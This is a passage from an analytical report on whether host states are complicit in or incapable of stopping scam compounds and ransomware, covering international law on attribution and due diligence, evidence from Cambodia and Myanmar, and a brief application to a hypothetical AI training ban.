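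Money explains much of the state's tolerance. Kings Romans claimed by 2023 to have invested $2 billion, more than a tenth of Laos's annual GDP. The government gains as a shareholder. In December 2024 Zhao received a state medal for giving about $59,400 to a provincial police command, according to The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle Magnate Awarded Medal for Contributions to Laos Security*. The United States had sanctioned him in 2018 as the head of a transnational criminal organisation.

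Lao police may be unable to enter the zone, but the Lao government wrote the lease and has acted there when China pressed it to. By early 2023, pressure from Beijing and the Lao government had led the zone's managers to close several scam operations, particularly those using enslaved workers. Many of the gangs then moved to Myanmar. In August 2024 the Lao authorities, working with China, ordered the remaining operators to leave by the 25th. Loughlin thinks this was largely for show, because the raids and deportations affected junior staff while the zone kept the same owners. The Star's *Golden Triangle SEZ in Laos vows safer future, new economy* (2025) describes a September 2025 tour in which the security ministry and the zone's managers presented the zone to foreign ambassadors as a modern city founded on safety.

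Ending the lease would cost Laos investment and might annoy China, where state media praise Zhao. Still, a government that has signed away its policing powers has a weaker claim to be powerless than one that lost territory in a war.

### Sihanoukville

In Sihanoukville, on Cambodia's coast, the ordinary Cambodian police control the area around the scam compounds, while guards control what happens inside. The city has no militia and no zone that the national police need permission to enter. Melbourne Asia Review's *How online scam centres have enabled crime syndicates to infiltrate Cambodia* reports that the compounds are visible from the street and that residents readily identify them.

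Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019. Many operators left the country, and scammers took over much of what they had built. Loughlin writes that compounds stood on property owned by politically connected businessmen, that foreign operators received citizenship and honours, and that officials quietly dropped investigations. Loughlin is describing Cambodia as a whole, and public evidence does not establish who owned each site in Sihanoukville. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian tycoon, along with four of his hotels and resorts, over the abuse of trafficked scam workers. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, who had advised two prime ministers, in connection with at least ten compounds.

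The compounds' owners earn rent, and Cambodia's ruling party relies on tycoons like them for money and loyalty. USIP estimated that scams in Cambodia brought in more than $12.5 billion a year, equal to about a quarter of the country's formal economy. Even a modest share of that would give many officials a reason to leave the compounds alone.

Cambodia's government could do more than the governments of the other two countries. It claims that between early 2025 and June 2026 it found more than 500 scam operations nationwide, closed more than 400 of them, revoked 25 casino licences and prosecuted 1,761 people. Amnesty International concluded in June 2026 that the crackdown had failed to dismantle the vast majority of sites, and identified 33 compounds in addition to the 53 it had found a year earlier. If the government's figures are even roughly right, they count against any claim that it was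 unable to act, because police who can close 400 sites in about eighteen months could have closed some of them sooner. Melbourne Asia Review reports that none of the Cambodian elites linked to the business has faced any repercussions. Capture explains this better than weakness does, because the police can enter the compounds, but the people who profit from them influence whether the police are sent and against whom.

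### What a compound has to import

Even a well-guarded compound needs electricity, an internet connection, workers and a way to move money. Other countries supply much of this, and they can cut it off without sending anyone in.

In 2005, China closed the border crossing to Mongla, a casino town just inside Myanmar where Zhao Wei had made his name, and cut the town's electricity. It did so after a casino there held Chinese gamblers for ransom over their debts. The casinos lost their customers and shut, which is probably why Zhao moved to Laos. An online scam is harder to shut down this way because its victims never need to cross a border.

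Workers are easy to replace. Many answer advertisements for ordinary jobs and learn only after they arrive that the work is scamming. When the army raided KK Park in October 2025, the messaging service Telegram filled with offers for the workers displaced by the raid. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025, for the Associated Press) reported that one company promised flights from Myanmar to Cambodia for people with passports and "safe transportation by car" for people without.

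The money usually passes first through other people's bank accounts. The gangs convert it to cryptocurrency, move it between digital wallets, and sell the cryptocurrency through brokers who return the money to the banking system. They can buy these services online. One Cambodian marketplace, Huione Guarantee, handled more than $24 billion in transactions in four years, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Compounds under different protectors can use the same channels, so Loughlin thinks enforcement in Southeast Asia will only move the problem elsewhere unless banks, property markets and cryptocurrency exchanges stop taking the proceeds.

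Thailand was selling electricity to Myanmar's border towns, so the power supply looked like an easier target. Thailand first cut power to Shwe Kokko and KK Park in June 2023, after the embassy's request. The compounds switched to generators, using fuel that came largely from Thailand. Satellite images show that more than a hundred new structures went up at Yatai's site between December 2022 and December 2024.

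The second attempt was broader. In January 2025 traffickers lured Wang Xing, a Chinese actor, to Thailand with a false job offer and took him to a compound in Myanmar. China then pressed the Thai and Myanmar governments to act. On 5 February, hours before Thailand's prime minister left for a visit to China, the Thai electricity authority cut the power at all five connection points with Myanmar. Thailand also cut off internet service and fuel supplies, according to Reuters' *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025).

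A photograph in Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) shows the lights on in Shwe Kokko that night. Thai Newsroom's *Myawaddy scammers conning victims as usual having prepared in advance* (2025) reports that the bosses had stored fuel and installed generators in advance. Electricity use in Shwe Kokko still fell by 40 per cent, according to The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025). On 6 February the militia handed over 61 people from the compounds, and about 7,000 came out in just over two weeks that month. China was putting pressure on the militia's allies at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of this the power cut achieved.

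It did not stop the compounds from growing. C4ADS, an American research group, examined satellite images of 21 compounds near Myawaddy and found construction or expansion at 14 of them during 2025. Solar panels also appeared at some sites, whereas in March Justice For Myanmar had found none on the compounds' roofs.

Thailand did not have to decide whether Myanmar was unwilling or unable to close the compounds, because it was only withholding its own goods. But the cutoff hurt people who had nothing to do with the scams. RNZ (2025) reported that drivers queued for petrol in Myawaddy, and that a resident farther south told CNN poor people could not afford generators. A gang can pay for diesel much more easily, since one company in KK Park had taken more than $100 million from its victims in less than two years.

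Many compounds turned to Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. Its terminals are small dishes that need power and a clear view of the sky, so no neighbouring country can disconnect them by cutting a cable. But SpaceX can shut them off, and in late 2025 it announced that it had done so to more than 2,500 in Myanmar. Kinetz found at least two compounds still using Starlink afterwards. At one, three terminals had stopped working but a fourth had not. The Associated Press sent SpaceX the locations of both compounds and received no reply.

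## When is a state responsible for criminals on its territory?

Thailand and SpaceX did not need a legal case against Myanmar's government to stop supplying the compounds. But if a victim state wants to claim compensation from the host, or retaliate in ways that would normally be illegal, it has to show that the host itself broke international law, which is difficult when private criminals caused the harm.

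*Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a brief for the American think tank Atlantic Council, argued that policymakers often need to know who is to blame for a cyberattack more than who carried it out. Analysts who start from the attacking machines and work upwards rarely find the culprit, because the internet makes anonymity easy. Healey proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens conduct, and set out a ten-step scale of state responsibility.

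| Step | What the state does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but cannot stop it |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack and chooses not to act |
| State-encouraged | Urges the attackers on as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support |
| State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details |
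| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own cyber forces, which then attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

Most Russian ransomware attacks probably count as "state-ignored". The scale suits single operations better than whole groups. Conti, for example, extorted hospitals for its own profit but also occasionally did favours for Russian intelligence. If the British account of Evil Corp is right, its espionage before 2019 was "state-ordered", but its ordinary extortion was not.

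Scam compounds are harder to place on Healey's scale. When Myanmar's generals asked Thailand to cut the power to Shwe Kokko and KK Park, they were in effect presenting themselves as "state-prohibited-but-inadequate". But if the army took half of Shwe Kokko's profits, "state-shaped" is closer. Sihanoukville doesn't fit any step well, because the scale has none for capture, where a government bans a crime while its officials sell protection to the criminals. "State-rogue-conducted" describes a military unit that attacks without permission, not a police chief who takes bribes to ignore crime.

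Healey's scale moves from incapacity to complicity between its second and third steps. The scale is a tool for policymakers, and international law works differently. If a crime falls below "state-ordered" on the scale, lawyers will usually treat it as the criminals' own conduct, and then ask separately whether the state failed in a duty of its own.

### When the crime counts as the state's own act

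The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds all states because states consistently follow it and regard it as obligatory.

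Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state. These organs include the army, police and intelligence services, and any group so dependent on the state that it has no real autonomy. The rule applies even when officials exceed their powers or disobey orders, but not when they act purely as private persons.

Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, the FSB officer in Perm who took $1.7 million from card thieves, would be a borderline case. He kept the money for himself, but he sold the use of his office. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who shot a French citizen after failing to extort money from him, because they had used their official position to do it. By the same reasoning, Russia might be responsible for the protection Tsaregorodtsev sold, but not for the thefts.

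Formal status also matters for the Karen militia. A lawyer could argue that the militia was an organ of the state during its time as a border force of Myanmar's army. Its soldiers' guarding of a compound would then legally count as an act of Myanmar, whatever the generals wanted. Myanmar could reply that the militia was a border force in name only and leased out its land as a private business.

Article 5 covers people outside the government whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, notes that a state can confer such authority by contract as well as by statute. In the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, the company that holds the lease runs its own police force. If Lao law or the lease gave that force its powers, Laos may be responsible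 when the force locks workers in a tower, even if no Lao official knew. Article 5 is less useful against ransomware groups, because a government is unlikely to pass a law that authorises extortion.

Most arguments about hackers concern Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case. If an intelligence officer tells a gang to break into a ministry, the break-in is the state's act. But each operation must be linked to the state in one of these ways, and a gang that goes beyond its instructions acts for itself. The alleged orders to Evil Corp would therefore make Russia responsible only for the operations it ordered.

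Control is more disputed, and two international courts have defined it differently. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them and helped choose their targets. The Court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States still lost much of the case, because arming and training the rebels was itself unlawful.

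The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. The judges asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army. Under this test, a state controlled an organised armed group if it financed or equipped the group and also helped to plan or coordinate its military activity. The group's acts then counted as the state's own, including those the state had never ordered.

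The International Law Commission pointed out in its commentary that the tribunal was dealing with a different problem, since it was trying a person and needed to know which rules of war applied. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility. Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars agree, though some think overall control suits cyberattacks better because states can keep their dealings with hackers informal and deniable. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed.

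The looser test would not cover many ransomware groups anyway, because it was meant for organised armed groups and loose collectives of hackers would not qualify. Conti, which had managers and a payroll, might count as organised, but a prosecutor would still have to show that Russian officials helped to plan its work. Chen and colleagues conclude that harbouring hackers, tolerating them, or even giving them money and tools is not enough to make a state responsible under either test.

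Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) reach the same conclusion about LockBit in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, the Chatham House paper on Russia's cyber proxies. They think the big Russia-based groups that rent out ransomware would be unlikely to meet Article 8, though it depends on the facts of each case. A group's ties to the state can also change. After the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, Russia's defence ministry took over supervision of many of Wagner's operations in Africa.

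Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own, and approval alone is not enough. In 2017 Putin said that patriotic Russian hackers might in theory have interfered in American elections. Hakmeh and colleagues doubt that such a remark could meet the test. To meet it, he would have had to clearly endorse the hacking as part of a Russian effort.

These thresholds make it easy for a state to benefit from crime without being responsible for it. Lowering them would take years of negotiation, and the states that benefit have no reason to agree. Hakmeh and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on states' responsibility for harbouring hackers, which does not require proof that the hackers worked for the government.

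### When failing to act is the wrong

A host state's duty to act against harm from its territory is called due diligence. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines or of conniving with Yugoslavia to lay them. The International Court of Justice (1949) found neither claim proved and never established who had laid the mines.

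The Court still held Albania responsible. It said that every state has a duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. A state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of such acts, or shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps foreign investigators out, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

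The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. Albania had watched the channel closely for months and had fired at British cruisers in May. After the British navy swept the channel in November and found the minefield, Albania protested about the sweeping but not about the mines. Experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest was 500 metres from the shore. The Court sent the experts to Albania, where they found that lookouts could see a blacked-out boat and hear its engine on a moonless night.

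The Court held Albania responsible for not sending a warning, which was within its means. If the mines had been laid the night before, there might have been no time to alert all shipping. But lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned the ships. Albania had almost no navy, and the Court did not fault it for failing to catch the minelayers or clear the channel.

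The French text of the judgment omits the word "knowingly", according to a United Nations paper. The omission makes little difference to the result, because the Court established at length what Albania knew. But a later claimant could use it to argue that a state is responsible for acts it should have known about.

In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took the staff hostage. In 1980 the Court found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they attacked. But it held that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy, because the authorities knew from the embassy's calls for help that they needed to act, had the means to do so, and did nothing. In February 1979 they had cleared an earlier group of attackers out of the embassy on the day of the attack. Two weeks after the November seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay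 until the United States returned the deposed Shah. The Court treated the occupation from then on as Iran's own act, much as Article 11 now provides.

In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), Uganda complained that its neighbour, then called Zaire, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels near their border in the 1990s. The Court accepted that states must not tolerate such groups, but it refused to treat Zaire's inaction as tolerance because it found that neither government could have stopped the rebels there. Judge Pieter Kooijmans disagreed. He thought that a state with a duty of vigilance should have to show what it had tried and why it had failed. His approach would help victims, since the host usually holds the evidence, but it would burden poor states that keep few records.

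The same judgment held Uganda responsible for failing to restrain armed groups in Ituri, a Congolese district that its army occupied. Uganda had no legal title to Ituri, but its military presence there gave it the same duty of vigilance as a government in control.

*Bosnia v. Serbia* limits how far a state can rely on claims of weakness. Serbia did not have effective control of the forces that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. But the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, and the Court held that this duty begins once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much the state must do depends on how far it can influence the likely killers, including through political ties. The Court found Serbia's claim that it had been powerless hard to reconcile with its known influence over the Bosnian Serb army, which it had paid and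 supplied. It also rejected the excuse that one state's efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might succeed. But it awarded Bosnia no money, because nobody could show that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre.

The Court warned that it was interpreting one treaty, not setting a rule for every duty to prevent harm, but the considerations resemble those in the other cases. In *Due diligence in international law*, Besson (2023) writes that the duty varies with several factors, including the state's knowledge, its capacity, its control over the source of the danger, and how severe the harm could be.

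If a duty of this kind applies to ransomware, Russia is probably in breach of it. Russia knows who some of the suspects are from American indictments, and the REvil raids showed that it can arrest people when it wants to. Cambodia would also struggle to argue that it is unable to act, given how many closures it claims. Myanmar can cite *Congo v. Uganda* for areas that rebels hold. That defence is weaker for Shwe Kokko, where the army had a long alliance with the militia and reportedly shared in the militia's income. As with Serbia, a court could ask what the army had done with its influence, even if Myanmar could not have sent in the police.

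### Does the duty apply to cybercrime?

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven norms for the use of information technology, including that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains how a second expert report clarified this norm in 2021. A state counts as knowing if it is aware of the activity or if someone has notified it in good faith. It should then take appropriate steps that are reasonably available and feasible to stop the activity. The state does not have to monitor everything that happens on its networks.

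The norm is voluntary. States disagree about whether it also reflects a binding rule, and they do not divide along the usual political lines. Most states that have published a position say that due diligence binds them in cyberspace, and the European Union and the African Union agree. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law, according to Hakmeh and colleagues. The United States and Britain are among the governments that complain most about Russian ransomware, so they do not accept the rule that would best support their complaint. They may be worried about what it would require of them, since criminals also rent servers in their countries.

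McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued that a due diligence requirement can be part of a specific rule, such as a treaty article, and that what it demands depends on that rule. On this view, *Corfu Channel* does not establish a general duty for states to police their territory for the benefit of foreigners. The opposing view is that the Court stated its principle in general terms, not limited to mines or ships.

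The International Law Commission took up the question as a separate topic in 2025. Ridings, the New Zealand barrister who leads this work, has asked in a lecture whether the Court has made it possible to recognize a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Her colleague Oyarzábal said in July, in his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), that it was too early to settle the legal character of due diligence. He wants the Commission to consider each state's ability and how international cooperation could help states that cannot meet the duty alone. He also wants it to study more closely what states "ought to have known", because better technology raises the standard for what a government should notice.

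Even if the duty is binding, it may not cover all the crimes in question. Strictly speaking, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts, so the norm has to mean something like acts that would be wrongful if a state committed them. Shutting down a foreign country's hospitals might qualify. Tricking a pensioner into buying fake cryptocurrency less clearly qualifies, since it does not obviously violate any right of the pensioner's country.

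Treaties can fill some of these gaps. Russia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have all joined the UN convention against organised crime, which requires them to criminalise acts such as money laundering and participation in an organised criminal group. For scam compounds, it would be easier to argue that a state had breached that convention or its protocol on human trafficking than that it had breached a general duty whose existence is in doubt. No state has yet made a comparable claim about hackers. Governments have publicly blamed other states for many cyberattacks, but Hakmeh and colleagues found no government that had explicitly linked such an accusation to a breach of international law.

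### What changed for terrorists after 2001

States can create a duty quickly when they want one. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to deny safe haven to people who finance, plan or commit terrorist acts, to stop them from using its territory against other states, and to bring them to justice. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution bound all UN members at once, including those that had never joined the treaty against terrorist financing.

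The resolution's duty to deny safe haven is not limited by the word "knowingly", and it also binds states that have not joined a relevant treaty. The resolution set up a committee to review what states had done, and the committee came to arrange technical help for states that lacked the laws or trained staff to comply. The resolution did not define terrorism, which left governments free to apply the word to their domestic opponents.

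A state that fails to deny terrorists a haven breaches its own duty, but this does not make it responsible for their attacks. Some lawyers thought that the response to the September 2001 attacks had loosened the rules of attribution, so that a state became responsible for the attacks of terrorists it harboured. The International Court of Justice's decision to keep the effective control test in 2007 does not support this view.

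In 2004 the Council went further with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Because it applies before anyone has been hurt, it is a closer model for an AI prohibition than any of the rules on ransomware.

### Would hosting a training run be a wrong?

Suppose the warehouse with a thousand chips is in a state that never signed the prohibition. The developers are private and take no orders from the government, so their conduct can't be attributed to the state, for the same reasons as with LockBit. Even if the state's own army were training the model, which would settle attribution, a complainant would still have to identify an obligation that the state had breached.

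A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court observed that no rule limits a state's armaments except the rules that the state itself has accepted. If a government may lawfully build up its army when no treaty forbids it, it is hard to see why it may not permit a training run. *Corfu Channel* is also hard to apply to training runs, because it concerns acts that violate another state's rights. A ransomware attack has a foreign victim from the start, whereas a training run uses electricity and produces a file of numbers that may not be used to hurt anyone for months, if ever.

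The best argument on the other side comes from environmental law. In its 2001 articles on hazardous activities, the International Law Commission said that states must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover activities with a low probability of causing disaster, and many people describe the danger from advanced AI in similar terms. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such a duty grows with the severity of the possible harm, so it ought to be very demanding if AI training could kill everyone.

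This argument has two difficulties. The 2001 articles cover harm that comes from an activity's physical consequences, and many later events would have to occur between training a model and a physical catastrophe. The climate opinion also relied on an unusually strong scientific consensus about the cause of the harm. Experts still disagree about whether a large training run is dangerous at all, so a host could say in good faith that it knew of no serious risk. It is therefore doubtful that a state outside the treaty, whether complicit or incapable, breaches any duty by permitting the run. Its position would change if it learned that the model was being used to attack other countries and did nothing, but by then the ban would already have failed.

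Article I of the MIRI draft treaty supplies the missing obligation for states that join, by requiring each party to prevent prohibited development within its borders. A complicit party would clearly be in breach. The position of an incapable party depends on how strictly a court reads "prevent". If the treaty requires a result, the state is in breach as soon as the run starts, even if it knew nothing. If it requires only reasonable efforts, a state that reported the warehouse and asked for help would have complied, even if the chips were still running. Drafters could avoid this dispute by adding a duty to report suspected sites and admit foreign inspectors, which even a weak government can usually do. Formal notice from the coalition would then establish that the host knew about the site. Twelve days is a short time to organise a raid but should be enough to report a site, since the Court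 expected Albania to send a warning in under two hours.

The distinction matters because other states may lawfully take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. The Security Council could extend the duty to states that stay outside the treaty, as it did with Resolution 1540, but Russia or any of the other four permanent members could veto that.

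## How can outsiders tell complicity from incapacity?

A host state's legal duty depends largely on what it knew and what it could have done. Outsiders can rarely observe either directly, so they have to infer both from visible events, such as whom the police arrest and what happens the night before a raid.

| Question | Answer that points to complicity | Answer that points to incapacity | How the answer can mislead |
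|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state stop the same crime when it is the victim? | Yes | No, local victims suffer too | Criminals may avoid local victims, so the question never arises |
| Who owns the sites? | Officials or their political backers | Rebels, or people without political ties | A landlord may not know what tenants do |
| Whom do the police arrest? | Only workers and junior managers | Anyone they can reach, including owners | The leaders may live abroad |
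| Do targets get warnings? | Often, and in many places | Seldom, or from one corrupt officer | A publicly announced crackdown is itself a warning |
| Does the state accept help? | It refuses or ignores offers | It asks for help | Governments also refuse out of pride or fear of interference |
| Does the activity return? | Yes, on the same site under the same landlord | Yes, but out of the state's reach | Honest enforcement also moves crime elsewhere |

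The first question works best for Russia, where the arrests of thieves who robbed Russian banks show that the police are able to act.

### Cambodia

Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) contains evidence on several of these questions for Cambodia. Its researchers interviewed 58 survivors of scam compounds there between September 2023 and May 2025, and reviewed rescue groups' records on 365 other victims. They identified 53 compounds using photographs, satellite images and survivors' accounts of their journeys, and visited all but one. They also listed 45 other places with similar security but no documented abuse.

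At 20 of the 53 compounds, abuse continued after the police or army intervened, and at nine of these the authorities intervened at least twice. The researchers found no sign that anyone had investigated another 18. They could not tell whether abuse had continued at 13 more. Only two compounds appeared to have shut after the state intervened, and one of those, on Bokor mountain, was operating again in 2025.

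Survivors said that police often stayed outside while a manager brought the person who had asked for rescue to the gate, and that the police then left without looking for anyone else. The government gave Amnesty a similar account, saying that police search for such people "often with the cooperation of the premises' owner" and that a request for rescue is not a formal complaint requiring a criminal investigation.

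In October 2024, Cambodian police reportedly detained more than 1,000 foreigners at a compound outside Phnom Penh, so they could enter in force when they chose to, unlike weak police who might stay outside because they fear armed guards. A young Thai woman told Amnesty that managers at the same compound tortured her a few months later.

Amnesty concluded that the state had acquiesced in the abuse and that its failures pointed to complicity. Amnesty uses "acquiescence in torture" to mean that the authorities knew or had reason to know about it and did not do enough to stop it. That doesn't require proof that officials wanted the abuse or profited from it. Montse Ferrer went further in an Amnesty press release, saying that the government could stop the abuses but "has chosen not to". Police carried out many of the rescues themselves, which is strong evidence that officials knew. The evidence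 that they chose not to act is less direct. Much of it comes from survivors who reached rescue groups, and Amnesty may have missed raids that nobody publicised.

In July 2025 Prime Minister Hun Manet ordered a national crackdown and threatened to dismiss officials who didn't cooperate. If he was sincere, this was close to a direct test of whether the state would obey an order to close the compounds. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) assessed the first ten months, using interviews with 73 more survivors. It found evidence that the authorities had intervened at 24 of the 86 compounds Amnesty had identified by then, or 28 per cent. Amnesty accepts that it probably missed some interventions. The government claimed more than 250 but named very few locations, so nobody can compare the two lists.

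Warnings of police visits were common. Eight survivors said guards or managers told them the police were coming and they had to leave. Two people from one compound described being driven across the country to another, and one said cars with military plates escorted them. In July 2025 a guard posted videos online that Amnesty traced to a compound known as Mango 2. On 21 July he posted from a compound on the Vietnamese border, just after witnesses had seen buses leaving Mango 2 and queuing at the border compound. Eight survivors said police regularly visited the border compound, where they drank coffee and collected dead bodies.

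None of this shows that the prime minister's office sent the warnings. Managers could have guessed that a raid was likely, because the government had announced the campaign, or a local commander could have sold the information. But the police cannot claim that they are unable to enter a compound where they have coffee.

The evidence on ownership is more damaging to the government. In December 2025 and January 2026, during the crackdown, Cambodia's gambling regulator approved the plans of 16 casinos on sites that Amnesty had linked to scam compounds. On Bokor mountain, three compounds stood on land that the state had awarded to the company Sokha Hotel in 2011 for ecotourism. The company told Cambodian journalists that it had leased one of the sites to another firm, which had since left. Amnesty found no evidence that the police had ever investigated Sokha Hotel. This doesn't prove that the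 company knew what its tenants were doing, but an investigator who wanted to close the compounds would start by questioning it.

The arrests count in the Cambodian government's favour. In December 2025 it reported 4,983 suspects, 168 of them alleged ringleaders and accomplices. In January 2026 it arrested Ly Kuong, a Cambodian tycoon whom the BBC had linked to several compounds, so at least one member of the country's elite has now faced consequences. But American officials had written in 2025 that senior Cambodian officials had profited from trafficking and that Cambodia had failed to prosecute a senator from the ruling party, according to The Cambodia Daily's *US warns Cambodia of systemic complicity in human trafficking* (2025).

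The government has ignored at least some offers of help. Amnesty sent it the list of 53 compounds in May 2025, and the government replied without mentioning the list. Amnesty sent the locations of all 86 in April 2026 and had received no answer when it published in June. A government might ignore a critic without being complicit, but Cambodia has also arrested people who could have helped it find the compounds. In February 2026 military police detained Mech Dara, a journalist known for his work on the industry, and made him delete photographs he had taken while investigating two compounds. At least 26 people had already been rescued from one of them.

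Incapacity is also part of the explanation. In the same month, provincial police dealing with a compound on Bokor mountain admitted that they were overwhelmed and might not have enough officers. Overall, the Cambodian evidence fits capture best, because the state carries out real raids and arrests, but someone warns the targets and the landlords keep their licences. Comparing the compounds by landlord would give better evidence. If those with well-connected landlords survived much more often than the rest, a shortage of police would not explain the difference.

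### The Shwe Kokko demolitions

In May 2026 Myanmar's military government announced that it would demolish part of Shwe Kokko. It had declared 322 buildings there illegal and chose 77 for demolition. The army, with the support of the militia that controls the town, pulled down 57 with machinery and blew up the other 20, finishing on 26 July.

Myanmar Witness, a project of the London non-profit Centre for Information Resilience, checked the campaign in *Shwe Kokko* (2026), published two weeks later. Investigators followed the official announcements daily and worked out where each building had stood by matching landmarks in the footage to detailed satellite images. They then compared that location with the government's map. They also used less detailed satellite images to date changes to the buildings, and checked official pictures for signs of AI editing.

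The official account was broadly accurate for the first few weeks. The 57 buildings that the army pulled down with machinery appeared to be expensive villas near the river. The discrepancies began in July. Overall, Myanmar Witness could not verify 10 of the demolitions the government reported, and found 11 demolished buildings missing from its list. In seven cases state media also exaggerated the building's height.

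| Date in July 2026 | Storeys, according to state media | Storeys counted by Myanmar Witness | Distance between reported and actual site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 520 metres |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 1,050 metres |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 670 metres |
| 16 | 12 | 7 | 420 metres |
| 19 | 12 | 3 (two separate buildings) | 750 metres |
| 22 | 17 | 7 | 510 metres |
| 26 | 17 | 7 | 270 metres |

The distances are approximate and are calculated from the coordinates Myanmar Witness published. The government released no new map on 26 July, so the investigators used the 22 July map for that date.

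Three of the demolished buildings also had no roof in the official footage, although satellite images from June showed roofs on the sites. The villa destroyed on 10 July had a blue roof in the footage, but no villa in Shwe Kokko had one in early June. Three official images carried the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model. Those three and four others tested positive for SynthID, an invisible mark that AI tools embed in images they create or alter.

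Myanmar Witness acknowledges limits to its evidence. Cloud covered the area for much of June and July, so it had few clear satellite images from the relevant weeks. The official footage often showed little besides the target, which made it hard to locate. The investigators did not try to document every demolition or establish which buildings scammers had used, and they could not determine why the discrepancies occurred. A SynthID mark does not show what an editor changed, and someone might have used AI only to sharpen a picture, though sharpening would not explain how two three-storey buildings became a single 12-storey one.

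Either complicity or weakness could explain a partly staged crackdown. The more obvious explanation is that the government was protecting a business it profits from. But the generals may also have failed to persuade the militia to give up its valuable towers, and so blown up some smaller buildings and called them towers. Staged enforcement is good evidence that a government wants credit it hasn't earned, but it doesn't show whether the government was unwilling or unable to earn it. The real demolitions are more informative, because they show that the army could work in Shwe Kokko with heavy machinery for two months, at least when the militia agreed.

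The army's campaign at KK Park in late 2025 is also hard to interpret. Officials said in December that they had demolished 413 buildings there. The Centre for Information Resilience had found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged, but it examined only the first wave of demolitions, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Kinetz quoted one analyst who saw the compounds' continued growth as a sign of the government's "inability to rein in the industry", and another who said there was "no real political will".

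How a government treats evidence may help outsiders tell complicity from incapacity. State television showed a steamroller crushing rows of scammers' computers. In November 2025 the Karen National Union, a rebel group with far fewer resources than the army, captured a different compound and gave Thai investigators 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards. Myanmar's state newspaper denied that the army had destroyed evidence and said that officials would release it as appropriate. If nobody copied the computers' data before they were crushed, weakness is a poor excuse, because keeping a hard drive is easier than crushing it. Whether a government takes easy steps like this is among the best evidence of what it wants.

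### Phones and maps

Phone location data can reveal contacts that officials don't admit to. Di Girolamo (2025), an analyst at the research group C4ADS, used location data that phone apps collect for advertising. He looked for phones that had been in one of four compounds near Myawaddy during 2024 and in the government district of Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital. He found seven, six of which had been in Shwe Kokko and one in KK Park.

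The phones appeared in at least eight ministries, the central bank and the presidential palace. One had been at the transport ministry, housing for ministers and the suspected home of the militia's leader, Saw Chit Thu. Another had been at the commerce ministry and two other government offices just before it reached Shwe Kokko. Di Girolamo also found 213 phones that had been in at least two of the four compounds, which suggests that rival gangs deal with each other.

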